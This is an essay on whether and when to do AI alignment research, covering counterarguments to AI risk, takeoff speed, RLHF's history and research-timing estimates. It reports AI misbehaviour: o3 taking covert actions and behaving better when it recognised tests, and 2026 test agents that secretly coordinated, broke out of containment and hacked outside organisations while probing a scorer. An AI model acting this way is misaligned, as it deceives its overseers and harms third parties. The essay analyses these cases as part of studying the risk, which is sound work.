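Katja Grace's first doubt was about what "pursuing goals" means. An ideal maximiser does whatever best achieves its objective, so it has a reason to control anything that might help. A real system could pursue an objective much less consistently. It might plan Walmart's strategy and forecast its sales without considering whether it could make more money by manipulating everybody's brains. Grace expected buyers to prefer systems like this if more single-minded ones kept causing trouble, just as employers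 often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She admitted that companies would probably still choose systems that are more single-minded than is good for society, because other people would bear some of the harm.

Developers now sell agents that work on tasks for hours, and Carlsmith had predicted demand for systems that could run factories and companies. Demand hasn't stayed mostly with systems that turn an input into an output, such as text or a picture, without pursuing a goal, which was one possibility Grace described. The agents of 2026 may still be the less consistent kind of goal-seeker that Grace had in mind, but companies are paying for longer plans and less supervision, and both make such agents harder to rely on.

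Grace also questioned whether AI systems' goals would be bad enough to matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If a programmer left out boredom, for example, an AI system might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replied that people make this kind of mistake when they write out values from memory, just as a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose. AI systems that learn from photographs almost never produce faces without noses. A system that learned human values from enough examples might therefore come very close to them, and an exact match isn't necessary, since people's values also differ.

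*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argued that the difference between a system's values and people's could be larger than Grace allowed. The comparison with faces also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a developer can't look at a system's goals the way anyone can look at a picture and see that the nose is missing. Grace herself made an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its developer wants. She wrote that such a system's real goals could be almost anything.

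Some people use a counting argument to judge how likely that exception is. In its general form, given in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the argument is that if there are many more possible Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that a system with almost any goal could have a reason to pretend, while only a few goals would make it behave well sincerely, so a system that behaves well is probably pretending.

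Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The same argument would imply that AI systems never work outside their training data, because far more of the possible systems that fit the data would fail on new cases than would succeed. But trained systems often do well on new cases. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so the number of possible bad ones is little evidence of which one a developer will get.

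This is a good objection to the counting argument but a weaker reason to expect alignment to solve itself, because AI researchers had to develop methods that help systems handle new cases, and they could easily measure whether those methods worked. Carlsmith's premises also don't require AI systems to pretend. He thought pretence was a fairly specific behaviour and was unsure how common it would be. Even without pretence, a company could deploy a dangerous system because it overestimated its ability to control it.

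*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a broader criticism of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI systems built with anything like current methods would have alien preferences and would kill everyone on Earth as a side effect of pursuing them. According to the essay, they rely on an analogy with evolution and never present a theory that data could prove wrong. This criticism is a fair reason to distrust great confidence in doom, but it applies less to Carlsmith's argument. He predicted that if deception will be a problem in sophisticated AI systems, people will probably see crude forms of it in simpler ones first, and researchers can check that.

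### Who else will notice the problem?

If the simpler systems do misbehave first, that might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined the classic arguments for AI risk, made this point in a 2020 interview that Carlsmith quotes. If progress is gradual and the problem is real, he argued, people should notice AI systems failing in strange ways well before the failures are catastrophic. They presumably won't keep building systems that fail this way, and they will have time to find solutions.

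Carlsmith calls such failures "warning shots" and expects a good number of them. He also gives examples of people holding back from dangerous technologies. Several countries cut their use of nuclear power after accidents, and hardly anyone has tried to clone human beings.

But he thinks it is overoptimistic to rely on warning shots, partly because noticing a problem doesn't solve it. A developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems may also produce fewer warning shots even if they are no better aligned, since they are better at predicting what people will catch. And some companies may understand the danger and continue anyway. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, but emissions continued.

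How much warning people get depends on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Shlegeris wrote in 2022 that if takeoff is slow, AI will cause obvious trouble before the most dangerous systems exist, and many more people will see the problem and work on it. If takeoff is fast, the people who were already worried will have to do most of the work themselves. The default objection is therefore much stronger under a slow takeoff, when ordinary incentives have time to operate. A newcomer could still do good then, for example by preparing methods for the people who arrive later, but she would be a small part of a much larger effort.

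Cotra suspects that disagreement about takeoff explains why some people expect AGI within a few years and still don't worry much about it. She asks how quickly physical technology would improve once AI could do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers. On a fast view, AI systems become vastly superhuman within months and then quickly invent things that would have taken people centuries. On what she calls a slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years, but AI first has to automate the factories and other physical work behind its own progress. She thinks most sceptics expect something much slower than either, in which AI might speed up research modestly or only keep it from slowing down.

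Ord's calculator example gives the sceptics' view some support, because it shows how automating a large part of a job can have a limited effect. But a slow takeoff removes only one source of danger. Carlsmith's six premises don't require a fast takeoff or a single AI system that takes over the world. If developers never learned to align AI systems, people could gradually lose control to many competing systems that produce most of the world's economic growth and new technology. Sceptics who expect a slow takeoff to keep people safe must also assume that people will use the extra time well.

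Recent evidence makes a slow takeoff somewhat less likely. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development, although by an uncertain amount. A fast takeoff would increase the need for people who are already working on alignment but give them less time for useful work.

### Deception in tests and escapes in practice

Researchers have since looked for the crude deception that Carlsmith expected. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from its user or secretly breaking rules. The training cut the rate of covert actions across a large set of tests from 13% to 0.4%.

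This improvement is weaker evidence than it seems that developers can fix the problem with little work. The researchers couldn't rule out that part of it came from the model recognising tests. The model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested, and it took fewer covert actions when it recognised a test. This is close to what Carlsmith had feared, because training can improve a system's behaviour in tests without changing what it does elsewhere.

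More serious failures followed in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

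These incidents fit Carlsmith's description of warning shots, which include breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources. They count against the idea that companies can be trusted to keep systems contained while they look for faults. OpenAI failed to stop its agents from attacking another company, even though it had strong commercial reasons to do so.

They are much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take over the world. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. That is a narrow, short-term aim, and Grace had argued that only long-term goals give a system a reason to gather power on a large scale. Hacking was also the skill OpenAI was testing, so the agents went too far with the kind of behaviour it had asked for.

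*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates several claims that are easy to confuse. One is that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which the tests of o3 support fairly directly. Another is that misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. The 2026 incidents, in which agents gained access that nobody had given them, show at most a limited form of this. A further claim is that people will permanently lose control, and the tests and incidents provide little evidence about that. People discovered and stopped the attacks, as the superforecasters would have expected. But Carlsmith also expected people to contain the early failures, so this is only weak evidence for choosing between his 40% and their 5%.

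Developers still describe the danger from their current models as low, as Anthropic did in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5. This is reasonable evidence that the model won't take over the world, since it probably lacks the ability, but it is poor evidence about later models. A developer's rating also depends partly on tests that the model may recognise as tests, and on the judgement of a company that wants to sell the model.

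Garfinkel was right that people would notice the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work for a time, but released more capable models within weeks. Commercial pressure will probably lead companies to fix most faults that customers can see. It gives them less reason to find out whether a system behaves well because of its goals or because it has recognised a test, if the system sells either way. The case for extra alignment research is strongest for problems like this.

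## Can alignment be solved before the dangerous systems exist?

If companies have little reason to look for some of the most dangerous faults in their systems, other researchers could look for them. But the systems that matter most don't exist yet, and Shlegeris told his Stanford audience that thinking ahead about a technical problem is very hard. He gave a 70% chance to the claim that thinking ahead does any good, called it "kind of sketchy", and thought people didn't challenge it often enough.

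### Starting with an easier problem

Shlegeris argued that researchers can begin with a simpler version of the problem, which he called a "relaxation". Suppose a researcher has an infinitely fast computer on a USB stick and wants to do good with it. She can run any program, including every machine learning method that exists today. Shlegeris said he still wouldn't know how to use it to make a drug for a particular disease, and he wasn't even quite sure how to use it safely to make a million dollars on the stock market.

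Any method that works on an ordinary computer would also work on an infinitely fast one. So if nobody knows how to use an infinitely fast computer safely, nobody yet knows how to align a real AI system of similar ability. Solving the easier problem, with the infinitely fast computer, might give researchers part of the answer to the harder one, and failing to solve it would at least show them that they are in trouble.

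MIRI had long chosen its research problems this way. Soares illustrated this with a computer the size of Jupiter and the simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. Programmers know in principle how to make such a computer maximise a score. It starts with every possible explanation of where the score comes from, discards those that don't fit its observations, and picks the actions that should score highest according to the rest. But the best way to get a high score may be to break open and alter the device that keeps the score, so this method is reliable only if the device is indestructible.

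A system that aimed at diamond itself would need to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep recognising them after it learned that atoms are made of smaller particles. Soares wrote that nobody could program such a system, however large the computer.

The example seems less fanciful after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to find out how their test's scorer worked. Soares had described a similar problem years earlier by thinking about an imaginary computer, but he hadn't found a way to prevent it.

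Unlimited computing power could also make the problem harder, because a search through every possible program may find strange and dangerous ones that a real computer would never reach. A student raised a version of this worry, and Shlegeris said that researchers weren't allowed to assume such dangers away. His argument still holds, because the owner of the USB stick could ignore its extra power and run an ordinary AI system. But a researcher who studies unlimited search could easily spend years on dangers that only unlimited search creates.

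### Building safety in from the start

Shlegeris relied more heavily on an analogy with computer security. He imagined an operating system for a satellite that carries nuclear weapons and will stay in orbit for 40 years. Nobody can change the software after launch, so it must have no security bugs. Some early design decisions will make its security far easier or harder to prove, so the engineers need to know how to build a secure system before they start. Shlegeris said this was most of his reason for thinking useful alignment work could begin right away.

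A reader who replied to the published talk was unconvinced. The reader wrote that security is probably the best example of abstract mathematics helping to make a real system safe, but that mathematicians could probably have worked out the mathematics while computers were being developed. Attackers also tend to exploit mistakes in particular systems, and those mistakes usually aren't conceptual.

The analogy is a good argument for doing alignment research before developers commit to a way of building advanced AI, but a weaker one for starting decades before anyone has a design. If companies have already committed to training large models they don't understand, the analogy may even suggest that alignment researchers are too late and that developers need to start again with a different kind of system.

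### What could anyone have said in 2010?

The same reader thought that safety engineering usually depends on small details, which engineers can't get without the design. Someone asked in 2010 to describe the AI of 2020 would probably have said little that helped to align it. The reader argued that anyone who thought researchers in 2020 could do better would have to believe that AI needed less conceptual progress to reach AGI than it had made in the previous ten years. Toby Ord calls this difficulty in foreseeing what a distant problem will look like "nearsightedness".

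Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, often compares making AI safe to making jet engines safe. According to Fortune (2023), he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. He expects repeated refinement to make AI safe in the same way.

LeCun is right that nobody can test an engine that doesn't exist. But he picked a technology that engineers managed to make safe. They never made hydrogen airships safe enough, and airlines gave them up. Repeated refinement may also fail if, as Carlsmith fears, the first serious mistake can't be undone.

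The objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because today's AI systems may be early versions of the dangerous ones. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with better training and extra software to help it carry out plans. Four expected something quite different. Two of the seven said researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely these were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can run experiments on an unknown design.

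Daniel Filan, one of the experts, warned that not long ago many people expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. He thought AGI might differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo.

So far the seven look closer to the truth. The agents of 2026 are still built around language models, with more reinforcement learning and better tools. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, there is little time for a completely different design to replace these agents. LeCun would disagree. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he considers this kind of language model uncontrollable but too weak to be a threat. If he is right, alignment researchers are studying the wrong kind of system.

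Even a model's direct predecessors may be a poor guide to how it will behave. Shlegeris argued in 2020 that no safety method should rely on facts about current machine learning, because those facts may stop being true as systems become more intelligent. OpenAI and Apollo Research found a similar problem with o3, which behaved better when it recognised a test, and a later model might recognise nearly all tests.

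The reader who replied to Shlegeris also pointed out that AI could change a great deal in a few years if AI systems did some of the research. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes this a serious concern. A researcher in late 2026 almost certainly knows more about the systems of 2027 than anyone in 2010 knew about those of 2020, but she may know very little about the systems of 2030.

### Has anyone solved a problem like this in advance?

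Shlegeris could think of only one case in which people had worked usefully on a technical problem about 20 years before it arose. Cryptographers had designed encryption that a quantum computer couldn't break, although no quantum computer was yet powerful enough to break the ordinary kind. He suspected that even they did it because they enjoyed the puzzle.

The American standards agency NIST (2024) has since published three standards for this kind of encryption. It started selecting methods in 2015, assessed 82 from 25 countries and released drafts in 2023. One standard is for general encryption and two are for digital signatures. The second signature standard uses different mathematics, as a backup in case someone finds a weakness in the first. Some experts thought in 2024 that a computer able to break existing encryption could appear within ten years, so the standards were probably ready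 in time. But NIST urged organisations to start adopting them because it expected the change to be slow.

This is a clear success, and the cryptographers at NIST were plainly preparing for a threat, whatever first drew people to the subject. But they had a great advantage over alignment researchers, as one of the students had already pointed out to Shlegeris. Cryptographers can say quite precisely what a quantum computer is and look for mathematical problems it shouldn't be able to solve, while nobody has a comparable description of AGI.

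MIRI looked for other precedents and commissioned two case studies from Katja Grace, one of them about the physicist Leo Szilard. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the study, Szilard correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, that it could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the war with Germany. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first bomb. He may have wanted to keep the idea secret or to interest the military in it, but the patent achieved neither.

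Szilard also persuaded other physicists to hold back sensitive results. This worked until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on fission, and its publication led several countries to start weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard had probably slowed the German programme, though it fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Szilard and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Szilard may therefore have had little effect, even though he was right years in advance.

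The other study was about the 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar, in California. More than 150 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and journalists met there and recommended pausing some experiments, according to *The Biorisk Question*, an article from the biotechnology company Asimov. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Asilomar concluded that the scientists were responding to seemingly immediate dangers that turned out to be practically nonexistent, although people often cite the conference as an example of scientists dealing with a danger early. The conference seems to have improved laboratory safety and may have prevented regulation.

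Neither case is much like alignment research, which has to find a technical solution for a machine that nobody has built. Szilard was trying to control who had a dangerous idea, and the scientists at Asilomar were agreeing on precautions.

Soares had more encouraging examples. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation that proved useful once people had general-purpose computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, and in 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play it perfectly, given time to examine every possible sequence of moves. It took 46 years after Shannon's paper for a computer to beat the world chess champion. These examples show that theorists can sometimes get far ahead of engineers. But Soares picked them because they succeeded, and none of the theorists had to finish before a dangerous machine arrived.

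### From a safety project to ChatGPT

The most relevant precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique from alignment research that trains an AI system towards a goal nobody can write down as a formula. A person compares two of the system's outputs and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such comparisons to predict which outputs people will prefer. Developers then train the original system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly.

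Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first wrote about the approach in 2015. Most of the researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and considered using simulated judgements, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him to use real ones. Their 2017 paper showed that the method worked in video games and on simulated robots. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

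The method was harder to apply to language. Christiano tried it on an early language model in mid-2017, but the results weren't promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. Other colleagues then began adapting the method for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The language work took about 2.5 times as long as Christiano had originally scheduled.

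RLHF is good evidence that people can do useful alignment work before they know the final design. In 2017, Christiano's team developed it on systems that played video games, and it later worked on chatbots unlike anything that existed at the time. But the team was only about five years ahead of those chatbots, and it made little progress with language until better models were available.

People still disagree about whether RLHF made the world safer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his work on it. He argued that researchers can't study the harder alignment problems properly until they have dealt with the basic ones, and that they learn more about how a method fails by building it than by speculating. Several more ambitious proposals also use the same components as RLHF. He accepted that RLHF discourages only behaviour that looks bad to people, so a system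 can still do harmful things that look fine.

Christiano's critics think he helped companies build more powerful AI sooner. One of Shlegeris's students had warned of this danger in 2020, and Shlegeris agreed that safety researchers perhaps shouldn't publish everything. In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

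Christiano and the critic were closer on the numbers than they first seemed. The critic was counting $200–500 billion in total AI investment in 2023, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have increased a total that large by 2–5%. He estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic still expected a larger effect, because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI.

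The evidence about RLHF's contribution is poor. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate outputs that reviewers rated highly, and a later version with RLHF. Christiano thought the later version was only modestly better, but OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time. The critic's example of a chatbot without RLHF was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

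Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up dangerous AI, because they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that timing matters and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. That is a good answer to the dilemma, but it doesn't settle whether the work was worthwhile. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, but he gave no comparable estimate of how much it had improved safety.

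### MIRI's change of course

While Christiano was working with the AI systems of the day, MIRI was developing theory that it hoped would apply to any design. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* listed problems such as how an ideal system should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't yet proved, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. MIRI had only three researchers when Soares explained the approach.

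MIRI has since made policy its priority. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. It would continue some technical research at a lower priority. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, MIRI also acknowledged that its main research initiative had "largely failed".

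MIRI's move toward policy work doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable. MIRI changed direction partly because ChatGPT had made politicians more willing to discuss extinction, which made policy work look more promising. Its disappointment is also better evidence about its own approach than about all alignment research. Christiano thought much early alignment work would be necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback, and it didn't. Several experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* said the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, although nobody from MIRI was available to defend those arguments.

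A newcomer who wants her work to be used therefore has some reason to prefer research on existing systems. MIRI's researchers could reply that such research works only until the systems become dangerous, and nothing so far rules this out.

### How hard would alignment have to be for research to matter?

Extra research changes little if alignment is easy, because companies will solve it anyway. It also changes little if alignment is practically impossible. It matters most if the problem is solvable but hard enough that companies might fail.

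Nobody knows which of these is true, so a would-be researcher has to give each some probability. The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for a large hypothetical programme of extra research.

| How hard alignment is | Probability | Solved in time without the programme | Solved in time with it | Contribution to the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 98% | 99% | 0.4 points |
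| Hard but possible | 40% | 40% | 50% | 4 points |
| Practically impossible | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The programme raises the overall chance of success from about 55% to about 60%. More than nine-tenths of that gain comes from the middle row. Without the programme, the chance of failure is about 45%, and 20 of those percentage points come from the bottom row, where the programme has no effect. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about AI may therefore have less reason to do alignment research, if she is moving probability from the middle row to the bottom one.

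Research still has value even if you are fairly confident that alignment is easy or impossible. If the middle row has only a 10% probability, the programme adds 1 to 1.9 points, depending on how the other 90% is divided.

LeCun belongs near the top of the table because he expects ordinary engineering to make advanced AI safe, though he thinks such AI will have a different design from today's language models. Christiano's retrospective puts him in the middle. He thought that working on tractable problems gave people a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman systems. But he considered it a completely open question whether AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He wrote that the existing arguments might justify a 50% chance of this, but not 90%.

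Yudkowsky and Soares are the least optimistic. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people should stop trying to build superintelligent AI. They don't think alignment is impossible in principle, but according to a footnote to Bourgon's update, both think humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting it.

Research could help even in the bottom row, in a way the example leaves out. If researchers found strong evidence that nobody could align advanced AI in time, governments and companies would have a better reason to agree not to build it.

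The boundary between the lower two rows also depends on how much time is left. A problem that needs 15 years of research is hard but possible to solve if dangerous AI is 20 years away, and practically impossible if it is three years away, unless AI systems can do most of the research. Accepting the shortest forecasts of late 2026 therefore means moving some probability from the middle row to the bottom one, and some from the top row to the middle, because companies would have less time to solve even the easier problems.

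## Is research done now worth more than research done later?

Even if researchers can make progress on alignment in advance, a year of their work now may achieve much less than a year of work when the dangerous systems are nearly ready. Shlegeris suggested measuring the difference as an exchange rate, meaning how much safety research in the year AGI arrives, or five years before that, would be a fair trade for a year of it today. He thought many researchers considered work in the final year five or ten times as important as work now. If they are right, a year of research today is worth five to ten weeks of research in the final year.

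Even if research done now is worth less than research done later, a graduate who starts now can still be working on alignment when AGI arrives. She gives up whatever else she would have done in the early years. Early research is probably a poor use of that time if she would otherwise learn skills that triple her later output. But if she would otherwise work in an unrelated job and learn nothing relevant, research worth a tenth as much as later research is still a gain.

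### Ord's argument for waiting

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) compares several uses of the early years. Its reason for waiting is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing years ahead which work will be useful. Ord imagines a woman who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then find that AI wasn't the most important danger, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more than technical research. Nobody could blame her for failing to predict this, but she could have reduced her exposure to bad luck by doing the work later, when she knew more.

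Ord also saw reasons to start early. One was what he called course setting, because a movement heading in the wrong direction loses more the longer it continues, so finding a better direction is worth more in the first year than in the tenth. Another was self-improvement, since someone who gets a degree or gains political influence early in her career has longer to use it.

Growth could produce the largest gains. Money that earns a few per cent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people can do far better. Ord thought an early hour of building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, but he warned that a movement that grows too quickly may change its values or collapse.

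Of Ord's reasons for starting early, only serial depth is a direct argument for doing alignment research itself. Serial depth is the number of research steps that people must take one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If alignment needs a long chain of discoveries, a thousand researchers in the final year may not make up for a decade in which nobody worked on it. But Ord was less certain of this argument than of his others. The examples he knew from business suggested that people need to start a couple of years ahead at most.

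Adam Shimi, a reader of *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, the published version of Shlegeris's talk, thought research needed much longer. He pointed out that most breakthroughs build on decades or centuries of quieter work, so people may have to do that work now for the breakthroughs to come in time. The gap between Christiano's first writing on RLHF and the release of ChatGPT was seven years, which is between the two estimates, though starting earlier wouldn't have shortened the wait for better language models.

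Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He thought it equally plausible that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If he was measuring both against a year of later research, these figures would make a year of movement-building in 2014 worth more than a hundred years of alignment research done at that time. He gave no calculation for either figure. He advised people to begin with movement-building and course setting, then acquire money and influence they could use against any risk, and leave most specialist technical work until last.

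### What changes if AGI is close?

Ord's figures depended on the risk from AI being a long way off. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. From this he concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Ord's own median date for transformative AI is now 2038, which is 12 years away, and Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027.

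Growth adds much less value over a shorter wait. Effective altruism has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how to plan for AI. If it grows by 20% a year and each new member recruits others at that rate, one extra member now leads to about 240 members after 30 years, nine after 12 years and 1.4 after two years. Savings that earn 3% above inflation grow more slowly, by about 40% in 12 years.

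Nearsightedness also matters less when the problem is close. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, it will probably resemble the agents researchers can study today. Shlegeris's exchange rate was between present research and research in the last few years before AGI. Anyone who expects AGI within five years thinks those last few years have already begun, so the discount for early research should mostly disappear.

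Ord expected his advice to go out of date. He wanted more work on growth and direction over the following decade, which ended in 2024, and more research on specific risks after that. By that schedule, his essay is no longer a reason to put off alignment research.

Research since Ord's essay partly supports him. MIRI's disappointment with its theoretical work is roughly what he had warned about. But RLHF, which Christiano began writing about only a year after the essay, has already been useful for systems short of AGI. Early research is less likely to be wasted if it also helps with the systems that come before AGI.

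### Researchers have to learn somewhere

Shlegeris gave another reason for early research, though he called it a lame one. Even if research today is only a tenth as useful as research in the last five years before AGI, people will want as much of that later research as possible. That requires a field of researchers trained before those five years begin, and they need something to work on until then.

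Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, took this more seriously in a reply to Shlegeris's talk, reproduced with *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. He wrote that research done now trains people who can find solutions later, when there is better evidence about what powerful AI will look like. It also earns them credibility, without which the companies building AI may not use their solutions. Finally, research might show which systems are risky, making companies less likely to build them even if nobody had solved alignment.

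Shah could therefore reject several of Shlegeris's cruxes and still want to do the same job. Shah's research didn't have to contain part of the final solution. Shlegeris agreed that these benefits were plausible and important. He also said that people who mainly hope to build a strong research community tend to do different research than he does.

The training a researcher gets from early work can be valuable compared with the research itself. Suppose a year of research now is worth a tenth of a later year, but makes the researcher 5% more productive in each of the ten years that follow. If those are the years that matter, the extra productivity adds up to half a later year, or five times the value of the original research. With only two years left before AGI, it adds up to a tenth of a later year, so training is another benefit that shrinks as AGI gets closer.

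Ord had allowed for much of this in 2014. He thought people might need to do some specialist research early to find out whether a risk was credible, to win the respect of academics, or to sustain a movement that would otherwise have nothing concrete to show. But these reasons justify only enough research to get the benefit. A small amount of good work might be enough to make the field respectable, and a lot of poor work could harm its reputation.

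One of the Stanford students raised that danger with Shlegeris, suggesting that if a movement starts too soon and fails, it may be harder to start again when it matters. Shlegeris considered this a strong objection. He knew people who believed that MIRI had damaged the field by attracting enthusiasts who discouraged respectable machine learning researchers from working on the subject. That worry was more serious in 2020 than in 2026, when the largest AI companies employ alignment researchers and their chief executives discuss the dangers of AI in public.

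### Saving money until the problem is clearer

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people who worry about AI should mostly save their resources for later, unless they expect a sudden takeoff. A gradual takeoff would let them wait to see which problems are real, while a sudden one would force them to rely on the work already done. METR's assessment of Anthropic weakens his advice somewhat, because it makes a gradual takeoff seem less likely.

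Saving also works only if the money can buy something useful later. If AI automates AI research soon, Forethought expects a shortage of capable people rather than money. It thinks funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. A donor who waited until 2028 to hire alignment researchers could do so only if someone else had already trained them. Hanson's advice is more convincing for a donor who expects AGI in the 2040s than for a student deciding what to do next year.

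### Which future should a researcher prepare for?

A researcher who is unsure when AGI will arrive has to decide which possible date to prepare for. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes how likely each timeline is from what it calls "leverage", meaning how much good a given piece of work does if that timeline is correct. If AGI is twice as likely to arrive in 2035 as in 2027, but a researcher's work would do three times as much good in 2027, she should prepare for 2027.

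Forethought compared three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It expects AI takeover to be more likely on the shortest timeline, when fewer people will be working to prevent it. People in AI safety also know today's leading companies well, and may have less influence if a government or a Chinese company takes the lead later. On longer timelines, people in AI safety would have more money, more colleagues and a better understanding of the problem, but governments and other institutions would also be more likely to deal with it without their help.

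Forethought argued that preventing a takeover is worth more if people would go on to make good use of the future. Preventing one achieves less if 20 people would then own everything than if power would be widely shared. Forethought therefore calculates the value of work against takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by the expected value of a future without takeover.

Mia and Will each estimated that expected value in their note. They assumed that nearly all of it comes from the chance of a future close to the best possible one, and that such a future requires four things to go right. Each percentage in the table is conditional on AI not taking over and on the things in the rows above having gone right.

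| What has to go right | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They think their values through and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
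| All four | 21% | 27% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The 2035 value is 1.29 times the 2027 value by Mia's figures and 1.54 times by Will's. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI automates its own research in 2035. Preparing for the 2027 case would be better only if she could cut the risk in that case by more than 1.29 points by Mia's figures, or more than 1.54 by Will's.

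Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would pass this test. It concluded that work to prevent a takeover probably has the most leverage if the wait is two to ten years, with direct work most valuable towards the shorter end and funding towards the longer end. Work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, probably has more leverage if the wait is over ten years, because people are then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from the improvement.

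The authors had serious doubts about their numbers. They wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the shortest timeline look the most valuable. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values, which are also the hardest to estimate. Mia called her figures there "illegible guesses", and Will was particularly unsure about the last row. The note also has a small error in its 2045 figures, reporting 14% when Mia's four estimates multiply to 16%.

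Mia's estimates of the future's value are four or five times Will's, but this makes little difference to the choice between dates, because each author's general optimism or pessimism cancels out in the ratio. A ratio of 1.3 or 1.5 is also small compared with the differences in what people can contribute by a given date. For example, a student who can't contribute before 2029 can't affect an outcome that is settled in 2027.

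### Is there time for a project that takes five years?

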